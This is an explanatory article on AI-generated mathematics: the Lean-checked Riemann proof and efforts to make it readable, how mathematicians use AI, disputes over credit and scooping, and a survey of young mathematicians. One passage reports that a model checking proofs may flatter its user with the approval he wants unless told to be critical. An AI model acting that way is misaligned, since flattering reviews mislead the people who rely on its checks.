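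Buzzard has a similar example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Two lines of code define what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as coded is false. The definition still compiles because it is well formed, but any attempt to prove it would fail.

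Someone who knows Lean would spot that mistake at a glance, but other statements are much harder to check. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, and the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases.

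Lean code sometimes proves less than readers assume. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean files. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers announces a proof of a 1960 conjecture, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers can easily misunderstand "checked in Lean" when nobody specifies what was checked.

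The Riemann proof is a much better case. A person has to read only about twenty lines to know what it proves, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, which goes through them clause by clause. In Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, if ζ(s) = 0, then s has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer.

The formal statement makes an exception for s = 1, where the zeta function has no value, because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, just as it defines 0 − 1 as 0, and with this convention Mathlib's ζ(1) works out to about −0.977. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the human project that produced these definitions. The first formal statement that David Loeffler announced had no exception for s = 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the artificial value happened to be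 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would be trivially false. People had to work out that the value isn't 0 and that the extra clause therefore makes no difference.

### Certainty without understanding

Understanding a result means being able to explain why it holds and use its ideas elsewhere, which takes more than being certain that it is true. For example, the first four odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7, add up to 16, or 4², and the first n odd numbers always add up to n². To prove it, suppose the pattern holds for the first n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Anyone who checks the algebra can be certain of the result and still be unable to explain why it holds.

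A square of n² dots grows into the next square by gaining n dots along one side, n along the top and one in the corner. That is 2n + 1 new dots, so each odd number after 1 forms an L-shaped border around the previous square. Someone who sees this may try the same reasoning on cubes and find another theorem. Starting from a single small cube, the layers that turn each cube into the next contain 7, 19 and 37 small cubes, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 equals 4³, or 64.

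According to DeepTech's paraphrase, a young mathematician who answered the MIT survey compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. The mathematician said that every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley won't know why the bridge has to be there.

Reading the Riemann proof line by line is impractical. Someone who read 10 lines of Lean a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 14 years to read all 17 million lines. One of the independent checkers went through the whole exported proof in 28 minutes. The code also had almost no explanation, and only one of its more than 175,000 files contained any comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

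In August, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that an important theorem might soon have a formally checked proof that nobody could explain, and such a proof appeared three months later.

### Making the Riemann proof readable

On November 23 Alpöge admitted that his figure of 250,000 pages had been a joke and that the written proof was about 60,000 pages long, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He added that he had been careless about length and bet that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary.

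Volunteers tried to trim the code automatically and found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools, many of them from well-established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean's library. Deleting everything the final theorems didn't use would have shortened the code by about 8%, Jay reports, but the trimmed version never compiled.

Rewriting worked far better. On November 25 Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two new versions he had made with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code. The readable one has about 300,000, with a clearer structure, plenty of documentation and a guide to navigating it. At the same 10 lines a minute, reading them would take about 16 and 63 working days. The readable version is about four times as long, so length is a poor measure of how hard a proof is to follow.

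Even the readable edition is code. The most ambitious attempt at ordinary mathematical prose came from Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo, who wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini and posted 164 pages the day after the announcement and 265 the day after that. Rubinstein (2026) describes the result, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, as a working draft. It covers only the zeta function and derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright.

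An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and outlines how they fit together. The argument starts with certain combinations of sums over primes and shows that, within some very long stretches of numbers, these sums never rise far above the square root of the number reached. An example of such a stretch would be 10,000 to 1,000,000, though the ones in the proof are much further out. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would eventually make one of these sums exceed that limit, so there are no zeros there. Zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there are none to the left either, except those at −2, −4 and so on.

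Number theorists know how to do the last two steps. The difficulty is getting the ceiling, which is also where Rubinstein's draft has its gap. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Torres (2026) collects both reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

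In late November, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) surveyed the readable accounts of the proof and found that nobody had yet written out the whole argument for human readers. On December 1, the day of the KQED broadcast, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

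### Is a proof that nobody understands only partial progress?

The argument for distinguishing a checked proof from an understood one begins with the purpose of mathematics. William Thurston, a Fields medalist, gave the classic account in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He rejected the idea that mathematicians have a quota of theorems to fill. He wrote that their success depends on whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math."

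Thurston drew part of his evidence from his own career. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Others then left the field. Some thought he would soon solve its remaining problems, and his papers did not make his way of thinking easy to learn. His later work on three-dimensional spaces also produced correct theorems, but this time he put much more effort into sharing how he thought, and a lively community grew up around the subject.

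The argument also depends on proof and understanding being separable. For centuries they mostly went together, because somebody had to understand a problem to prove anything about it. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney writes that mathematicians used proof as a substitute for understanding because understanding is hard to measure. He thinks the two have been separating for about 50 years, and his main example is the four-color theorem.

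The four-color theorem is that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions have different colors. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to thousands of cases and had a computer check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, or go through it from beginning to end, and that nobody could do so here. Part of the evidence was a computer's output, which is more like an experimental result than a deduction. Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had to change what they meant by "proof" to accept the theorem. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a valid step in an argument.

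Formal checking has resolved much of this objection. The four-color theorem now has a formal proof. A small kernel and several independent checkers deserve more trust than one large program, or than Simon. We still trust them partly because computers have worked properly in our experience, but our trust in human referees also rests on experience.

Thurston, by contrast, thought people hardly doubted the theorem and were bothered because they still wanted what he called "human understanding" of the proof. Better checkers cannot supply that understanding. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Enayat (2026) draws on the philosopher Yehuda Rav to make the related point that proofs contain methods, constructions and connections to other problems, so a person who learns only that a theorem is true misses most of what its proof offers.

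A computer proof from 2016 is an extreme example. The problem was to color each whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² were all the same color. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof takes up 200 terabytes, and the only reason in it is that every alternative fails.

If understanding is a main goal of mathematics, a proof that has been checked but not understood achieves only part of what mathematics aims for. Tao describes five stages. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Then other mathematicians digest and accept it, and finally the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". By that account, the Riemann proof had completed two stages by the end of November. Tao considers the final stage the most valuable, and AI systems depend on it because they train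 on theories that people have already put in good order.

Thomas Hales, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, has a different idea of what mathematics is for. He values its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization." Referees could not fully certify his own 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, and turning it into a formal proof took about 20 person-years.

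True theorems can also be useful to people who don't understand their proofs. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime and showed that it is always correct if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians now know that the test is reliable, and nobody had to follow Alpöge's argument to find out. This is a good reason to call the Riemann proof progress, but not complete progress, because many number theorists already believed the hypothesis and hoped a proof would bring new ideas.

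The value of checking a proof depends on how much people doubted it. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the formalization of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions "close to worthless" on its own. Nobody doubted her proof. The people formalizing it wanted to understand it better and build tools for later work. With the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, everyone first wanted to know whether the proof was correct, so the formal proof was worth a great deal.

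In his November slides, *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) lists teaching, searching for results and exploring new mathematics among the uses of formal proof. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalizing everything as quickly as possible would probably do lasting damage.

Defenders of machine proofs can also point to human proofs that very few people understand. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians use even though nobody expects any one person to hold the entire proof in mind. A community can therefore manage without any one member understanding all of a proof. Still, different people wrote and understood the parts of that proof, and a newcomer could ask them questions. When Alpöge released his code, there were no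 such people to ask about the hardest part of the Riemann argument.

The most hopeful reply is that AI can explain proofs as well as find them. Williamson and his colleagues had an early success of this kind while looking for large hypercubes, the higher-dimensional relatives of squares and cubes, inside a network whose points are all the ways of ordering n objects. Overnight, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a short program that built much bigger hypercubes than they had expected, but they didn't know why it worked. After several days of "decompiling" the program, they had a natural construction for every n and could show that its dimension was within a constant factor of the best possible.

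The Riemann proof is far larger, and so far AI has been better at explaining the problem than the solution. On November 28 Claude Fable 5.2 wrote an interactive introduction, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), for the Yale biologist Casey Dunn. Most of its chapters cover material people have been explaining for generations. Rubinstein had help from three AI systems with the new part, but thirteen hypotheses still lacked proofs in ordinary prose.

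Tao expects AI's explanations to improve but sees a danger in making them too smooth. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. A polished AI text may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers and covered at least one page in frustrated notes. He eventually came to understand how Bourgain thought and began to seek out his papers.

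## How research is done, shared and credited

Rubinstein used three AI systems to turn part of Alpöge's code into readable mathematics, but mathematicians now use AI for more than explaining finished proofs. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker says he has used it to prove and formalize new theorems, write software, prepare teaching notes, proofread exams and papers, and keep up with recent results. Many of these uses barely affect anyone else, but a tool that can find a proof in days also makes it riskier to talk about an unsolved problem and harder to decide who deserves credit for the solution.

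### Working with AI, task by task

Pavel Etingof of MIT wrote *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide to everyday use for students, in May 2026 (Etingof, 2026). He tells them to keep up with the mathematics in everything they discuss with AI. They should check and understand any output they use, rewrite it in their own way, and be able to explain every step on the spot. Etingof expected the guide to go out of date "in no time", and parts of it did.

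A student can start with a literature search, stating a question precisely and asking a model what is already known about it. This is especially important if AI suggested the question, since somebody may have answered it decades ago. But models sometimes invent references or cite real papers for statements that aren't in them. Many older articles are behind paywalls, and a model that can read only the abstract may guess at the rest.

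AI is also useful for testing examples. Suppose a student notices that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 and guesses that it always is. A few lines of code show that the pattern breaks at n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41². Examples in real research can be much harder to produce. Andrew Sutherland, who wrote this part of the guide, says making an abstract question concrete and then writing, testing and running the code might once have been an entire research project. In May he thought AI was often better at disproving conjectures than at proving them.

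Etingof says mathematicians weigh how much a calculation might reveal against how tedious it would be, and often skip it. If AI makes these calculations less tedious, he argues, more of them are worth trying.

Etingof recommends giving a model about ten pages at a time to check for errors. The models he used were good at catching misprints and undefined notation but weaker on subtle mathematical mistakes. He gets better results by asking about one proof at a time and telling the model to be critical, because otherwise it may just give him the approval he wants.

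He suggests a similar routine for proving a lemma, a smaller result on the way to a theorem. The student asks one model for a proof, then asks a second model to look for mistakes in it. The student passes the objections back to the first model, and the exchange continues until the first model gives up or the two agree. The student reads the proof only after the exchange ends. Agreement isn't strong evidence that the proof is correct, because the models may have learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, but the routine saves the student from reading a lot of bad proofs.

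Some authors now describe this kind of help in their papers. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a November paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, includes an "AI Acknowledgement". Two versions of OpenAI's Astra helped with drafting and some of the proofs, and two other models helped with the writing. The authors take responsibility for the results and have released Lean files for them.

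Reading AI-produced papers has become another job. On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results, by the count in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). One was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that, for many optimization problems, it is very hard to improve even slightly on the approximate answers that a standard method gives. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Aaronson reports that when she asked Astra for a sensible statement of what one central construction does, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

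The guide's most dated advice is about whole proofs. Etingof warned students to be very skeptical of any AI proof of a new statement because models were better at imitating known arguments than at producing original ones. Six months later, three computer scientists published a paper and said its main ideas came entirely from AI.

### The minimum spanning tree paper

A company wants to connect four towns, A, B, C and D, as cheaply as possible. The possible cables and their costs are AB (1), BC (2), AC (3), CD (4) and BD (5). One simple method is to go through the cables from cheapest to most expensive and buy each one unless it would complete a loop. The company buys AB and BC, skips AC because A and C are already connected, buys CD, and skips BD. The total cost is 7, the lowest possible for connecting all four towns. The chosen cables form a minimum spanning tree.

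Computer scientists wanted to know how fast a program can find such a tree in a very large network. Just sorting the cables by price takes more than twice as long when their number doubles. A linear-time algorithm would need at most a fixed number of steps per cable, however large the network. Researchers already had one that makes some of its choices at random. The best algorithm without random choices missed linear time by a factor that grows so slowly it would stay below 5 for any network anyone could store. Closing the gap therefore has little practical value, but the problem had been open for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on this one too.

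Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) closed the problem on November 23 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In a passage that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they write that Astra 6.2 generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention." They then carefully verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it.

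AI clearly produced this result, but the people did important work. With the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge released the code and other mathematicians then had to work out what it meant. Khanna, Putterman and Song did some of that work before they published, so readers got a version that three experts had already understood and cleaned up. The quoted passage is an unusually frank account of who did what, though it leaves open how they chose the problem and how many attempts failed.

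Other researchers picked up the result quickly. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* was out before the end of November and already cited it.

### Heavy users and "AI vegans"

On November 16 four mathematicians discussed AI in a packed lecture hall at MIT. In *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, Chu (2026) reports that Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years. The article also uses the term "AI vegans" for mathematicians who do not use AI at all.

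Panelist Tristan Buckmaster is at the other end of the range. He and Alpöge had used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively for almost a year. He told the audience, "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding." He evidently sees no conflict between caring about understanding and getting a lot of help from machines.

Baker says the most important thing AI has done for his research is help him understand ideas that interest him. He would be thrilled if he could freeze the present moment. But he is also angry about how AI companies treat mathematicians, and he mourns the culture he expects to lose. He quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who loves feeling that she is in conversation with the people whose papers she reads. Yu compares AI-generated mathematics to an album of AI-generated songs from a favorite band, which she wouldn't buy. Baker agrees that there is much to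 grieve but thinks mathematicians will have to adapt because AI isn't going away.

People avoid using AI for several reasons. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and tries to avoid AI-generated text, The Next Web reports. Others object to AI's effects on the world. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which thousands of mathematicians have signed, raises a problem specific to the field. Because computers can check formal proofs automatically, mathematics is an easy source of training data for general-purpose models, which companies may then sell for warfare or mass surveillance. The declaration suggests that protecting mathematicians' values may be worth getting results later.

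Both attitudes appear in *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, an August article in Monash Lens by a mathematician about two recent collaborations. Saul Freedman agreed to work with the mathematician on the "semiregularity problem", a question about highly symmetric networks, only if they did it without any AI. He was worried about AI's environmental and social effects. They answered the question, which had been the subject of dozens of papers. Two colleagues then said they had tried language models on the same problem without success.

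The other collaboration began with an email from Aluna Rizzoli. The article's author and several collaborators had spent more than two years and a lot of computing power looking for a certain object inside the Monster group, an enormous algebraic structure. Rizzoli had found it in 43 hours on a supercomputing cluster, using a method ChatGPT had generated. The method was an intricate extension of a known algorithm, and the original team would have needed months to develop it.

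These stories show that people working without AI could still beat people using it in the summer of 2026, but this may not last, because the models that solved the autumn's famous problems came later. The Monster group story better illustrates what people lose by not using AI, because AI produced the kind of laborious generalization that specialists could have done but hadn't.

Heavy users of AI also accept that there is a case for sometimes working without it. Etingof compares students who give their exercises to AI with runners who train for a marathon on a motorcycle. He tells beginners to try a problem themselves first, or to ask for a hint instead of a solution, because they develop intuition by struggling with problems. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, says in the Korean news report *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) that even a simple exercise may have several solutions,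 and that a student who accepts AI's solution misses the chance to look at the problem in different ways.

Abstaining can protect the way a person thinks, but it can't stop somebody else from giving the same problem to a machine.

### Sharing ideas when a proof may take days

Mathematicians have usually been fairly open about unfinished work. In the same Korean report, Sang-il Oum of the Institute for Basic Science says that, in his experience, people who have written a paper don't rush to release it. He says they think further and improve it, then give talks so that everyone can move forward together.

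This openness was relatively safe because proofs took a long time to find. If a student described a problem over coffee, the listener would probably need months to catch up, and would know whose problem it was. A year's head start, once good protection, offers little if the listener, or someone who hears about the conversation later, can give the problem to a model and have a proof within days.

The clearest example is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, which began with a rumor and led to a proof within days. Even without any mathematical detail, a rumor that someone has solved a problem suggests that it is within reach, which helps others decide where to use their computing power. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, across all the problems they tried, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Few organizations would commit that much computing power without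 some reason for optimism. A rumor about the method is even more useful because it narrows the search.

On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and its rival OpenAI released its own later that day. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large grids there are efficient formulas for the determinant but, as both companies proved, none for the permanent. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, though Anthropic proved a somewhat higher minimum size for the permanent's formulas than OpenAI did.

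A researcher can't easily find out whether a problem is safe to discuss. Baker has dozens of problems in his notebooks that the public models can't solve, but companies have stronger models they haven't released. Henry Yuen learned this in the summer, when an unreleased model solved the problem that GPT-5.5 had made little progress on.

Researchers can reveal their ideas by using AI tools. Etingof tells students not to upload anyone's unpublished work without permission, and to check whether the company may train its models on what they type. This advice came last in a list of general tips in May, but by September the issue had become one of the main questions in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

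Scooping means publishing a result before others who were already working on it. It long predates AI, and people can choose not to do it. Rizzoli could have published his discovery alone, but he knew who had been searching for it and invited them to write a joint paper. A company that works through hundreds of open problems may not know which ones are somebody's dissertation topic.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

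Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge proved on August 15 that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, he heard through Alpöge on September 3 that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. "When I heard 'forced,'" he wrote, "it was a bright red flag." Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach, and Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else who was using it.

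Buckmaster then questioned OpenAI, as Simon Willison describes in a blog post that quotes both sides. He asked for the date of OpenAI's first prompt and got no direct answer for some time. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI had sent it within the previous few days, after news of his work reached the company. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer.

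OpenAI says it realized only later that the rumor it had heard on September 1 was connected to Alpöge and Buckmaster. The company denies having seen their work. It says Buckmaster's prompts to Codex over the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science.

The two accounts agree that news of a rival's success prompted OpenAI to start, which the company has never hidden. They differ over whether anything more specific reached the company or its model. The shared method is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. It is harder to tell whether the drafts were in the model's training data. OpenAI's September 21 announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, gives August 28 as the day training began. This was after the breakthrough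 of August 15, so the dates alone cannot rule it out. OpenAI's denial covers the period of the breakthrough, but outsiders cannot check it without the company's records.

### Priority, authorship, responsibility and acknowledgment

"Credit" can mean priority, authorship or acknowledgment. Priority belongs to whoever had a result first. Authors normally take responsibility for a paper's mistakes, and they should acknowledge the people whose earlier ideas they used. People seldom had much reason to distinguish the three kinds of credit when one person found a proof, wrote it up and listed the papers it relied on.

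The two teams in the Navier–Stokes case proved different theorems, so their claims to priority conflict less than the anger suggests. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their theorem, on the Euler equations, the night before OpenAI announced its own on Navier–Stokes. Scientific American notes that mathematicians widely saw the Euler result as a step toward the Navier–Stokes one. On that view, OpenAI scooped two people who were already on their way to the same result, even if nobody at OpenAI had seen their work. Whether this was also misconduct depends on what OpenAI knew and used, which remains in dispute.

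In a statement of September 10, the European Mathematical Society pointed out that OpenAI is the paper's author, although the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together (EMS (2026)). No individual is named as an author. Before publishing, OpenAI had offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish his own work, or to let him write a paper about OpenAI's result. It would not invite Alpöge as a coauthor, because he worked for a competitor. Rizzoli also had a result and invited people who had been working on the problem, in his case the Monster group team, but he did not split up a team for commercial reasons.

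Etingof tells students that they get full credit for a paper's results even if AI helped with some of the proofs. This is reasonable for a lemma or two, but much less convincing when AI supplied the main ideas, as it did for the minimum spanning tree paper. Khanna, Putterman and Song did not claim those ideas as their own. Their names on the paper mean that they checked the argument, made it clearer and will answer for it. That is respectable, but it isn't what authorship in mathematics has usually meant.

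Etingof would not list an AI model as a coauthor, because it cannot take responsibility for mistakes. Many journals also forbid AI coauthors. Formal proof removes part of that responsibility, but people still have to answer for the statement and for how the paper describes it. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, Christoph Brune and Tim van Erven argue that people must also remain responsible for understanding a result and judging its value. By that standard, nobody had taken full responsibility for the unique games proof when OpenAI released it, because it seems that no human had understood it yet.

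A checker doesn't help with acknowledgment, because a formal proof can be correct without naming the people whose work it depends on. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper cited Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose strategy its proof closely resembles, as EMS noted. That satisfied the academic rule, but a citation does little for researchers if the public hears only about the company. Baker complained that much of the news coverage never mentioned Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

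The physicists who checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof made a more basic complaint in November, that it did not properly credit the earlier human work on which it rests. Moshkovitz found many of the citations in the unique games paper irrelevant or confusing. Etingof advises asking the model repeatedly for its sources and the closest related work, then checking each item by hand. He also warns that AI can reproduce someone's argument without a reference, so a person who pastes it into a paper may plagiarize without knowing it.

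### Proposed rules

The Leiden Declaration came out on June 2, three months before the Navier–Stokes dispute. It grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University, and Kra was among the 16 people who drafted it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and the declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,487 names.

Its drafters ask mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to actively try to find and credit the sources behind a result. If mathematicians can't trace those sources adequately, they should say so in print. The drafters want credit and responsibility to stay with people. They also want results to go through peer review, which press releases and blog posts may support but not replace, and they oppose training AI on authors' work without consent.

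These recommendations cover much of what went wrong in September, including the question about Buckmaster's drafts, but they do not cover scooping. Someone could hear a rumor about unfinished work and give the problem to a model without violating any of them. The recommendations are also not binding, and their drafters point out that mathematicians have no recognized role in companies' decisions.

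*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted on September 11, is angrier and less specific. Its first 25 signatories are all Fields medalists. They argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that AI companies are harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They say rushed announcements leave no time to write up results properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. The medalists call for urgent action but propose no rules. Tao regretted that they had not had time to consult people as widely as the Leiden group did. The statement had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

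One of those responses is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicts that the medalists' objections "will not age well". What counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has changed before, from geometric constructions to computer-assisted proofs. Interpreting an AI system's output may take "a village of mathematicians", which Nguyen doesn't think is necessarily bad. This partly answers the concern about understanding but not the one about attribution, because a change in what counts as a proof is no reason to stop citing the people whose ideas it uses.

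OpenAI had already addressed these concerns in August, when it published a statement on "responsibility to the mathematical community" alongside its ten results. After the medalists' declaration, it approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduced the group on September 21. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton is its host.

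The group has nine members, including the Fields medalists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. Hairer had signed the medalists' declaration, while Gowers had publicly explained why he hadn't. Another member, Ulrike Tillmann, is a vice president of the International Mathematical Union. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that the members receive no money and that no AI company takes part in their conversations. The members have agreed to keep confidential information to themselves but have accepted no other limits on what they may say in public.

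AGMAI will advise any AI company whose models are likely to matter to mathematics, and it publishes its recommendations, but it has no power over what a company does. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results at once. OpenAI said on the day of the launch that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, and that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians.

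The October 6 release followed, on the group's recommendation. Moshkovitz's experience with the unique games paper suggests that the group did not get every result into readable form, or all the citations in order, before the release. But waiting could have left students working for months on problems that OpenAI had already solved. Mathematicians want the companies to release results promptly and also to make them readable and properly cited, and neither the Leiden recommendations nor the medalists' declaration resolves the conflict between the two.

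Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard later that month. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that experts in each subject guide the libraries of formal proofs. It also recommends crediting mathematicians for their part in large collaborations and counting databases, interactive work and exposition as publications. If departments and journals did this, people who make a machine's proof understandable could count that work as a publication.

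Journals are still working out their own policies. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees agreement forming that a journal should judge the quality of the mathematics, not how much of it came from AI. He supports this but points out that somebody else will have to decide what each author contributed. A journal with such a policy would treat the minimum spanning tree paper like any other, and readers would have to rely on what its three authors chose to disclose about their contributions.

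## What the survey of young mathematicians found

In September, while prize-winners and AI companies argued over credit, three MIT doctoral students, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, asked young mathematicians without permanent jobs how AI was affecting them. They published the answers on October 29 in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, and revised the paper on November 4. Many news reports repeated the finding that about 70% had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and some put it more strongly. DeepTech's headline, for example, was that AI had made 70% of graduate students think of quitting.

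### Who answered, and when

The questionnaire was open from September 17 to October 8, according to *《模型一代》一文爆火* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese essay on why AI worries the young more than the old. (The essay mistakenly calls the three authors professors.) About 85% of the 268 respondents were graduate students and 15% were postdocs, so the results mostly describe people still working toward a doctorate.

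Respondents came from nearly 60 institutions in at least five countries, with most in the United States. Each institution had fewer than five respondents on average, but the spread was probably uneven because the survey started in MIT's own department. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that participation was voluntary and that the authors stress the sample does not represent the whole mathematical community.

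The survey opened nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof and closed two days after the company released 372 more results, so respondents answered during the worst shock their field had yet had from AI. They did not know about the Riemann proof, which came six weeks after the survey closed. As late as October, Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together in about 2050, according to DeepTech. By the time Mularczyk appeared on *Forum*, her data were almost eight weeks old.

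### Careers and motivation

The question behind the 70% figure was whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math after your PhD/postdoc" had "increased or decreased over the last couple of months". Romero, who quotes the question, says the comparison was with mid-July. The table combines his figures with those in Huxiu and Radar Digital. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

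| Subject of the question | Negative answers | Positive answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | about 9% higher | about 21% |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier | about 17% |
| Motivation to do research | 76.5% lower | about 10% higher | about 13% |
| Using AI in research | 54.8% dislike it | about 31% like it | about 14% |

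Not everyone answered every question. The 69.9% of answers to the first question that were negative must come from a group smaller than the full 268, because 187 out of 268 is 69.8% and 188 is 70.1%.

Sources also differ on which question produced the 76.5% figure. Huxiu gives it for motivation, and Romero's rounded figure of 77% agrees, but Radar Digital gives it as the share who would be dissatisfied if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Both questions could have produced the same percentage, but the motivation figure is better supported. Romero reports that 86 people would be "very unhappy" if AI solved their problem and six would be "very happy".

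Of the respondents, 81% said they had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI. Radar Digital adds that 8% had already decided to change course and 56% were undecided. It is unclear whether the last two figures are percentages of all respondents or only of the 81%, but the 8% comes to about 20 people either way. Changing academic plans could also mean moving to another branch of mathematics rather than leaving the subject.

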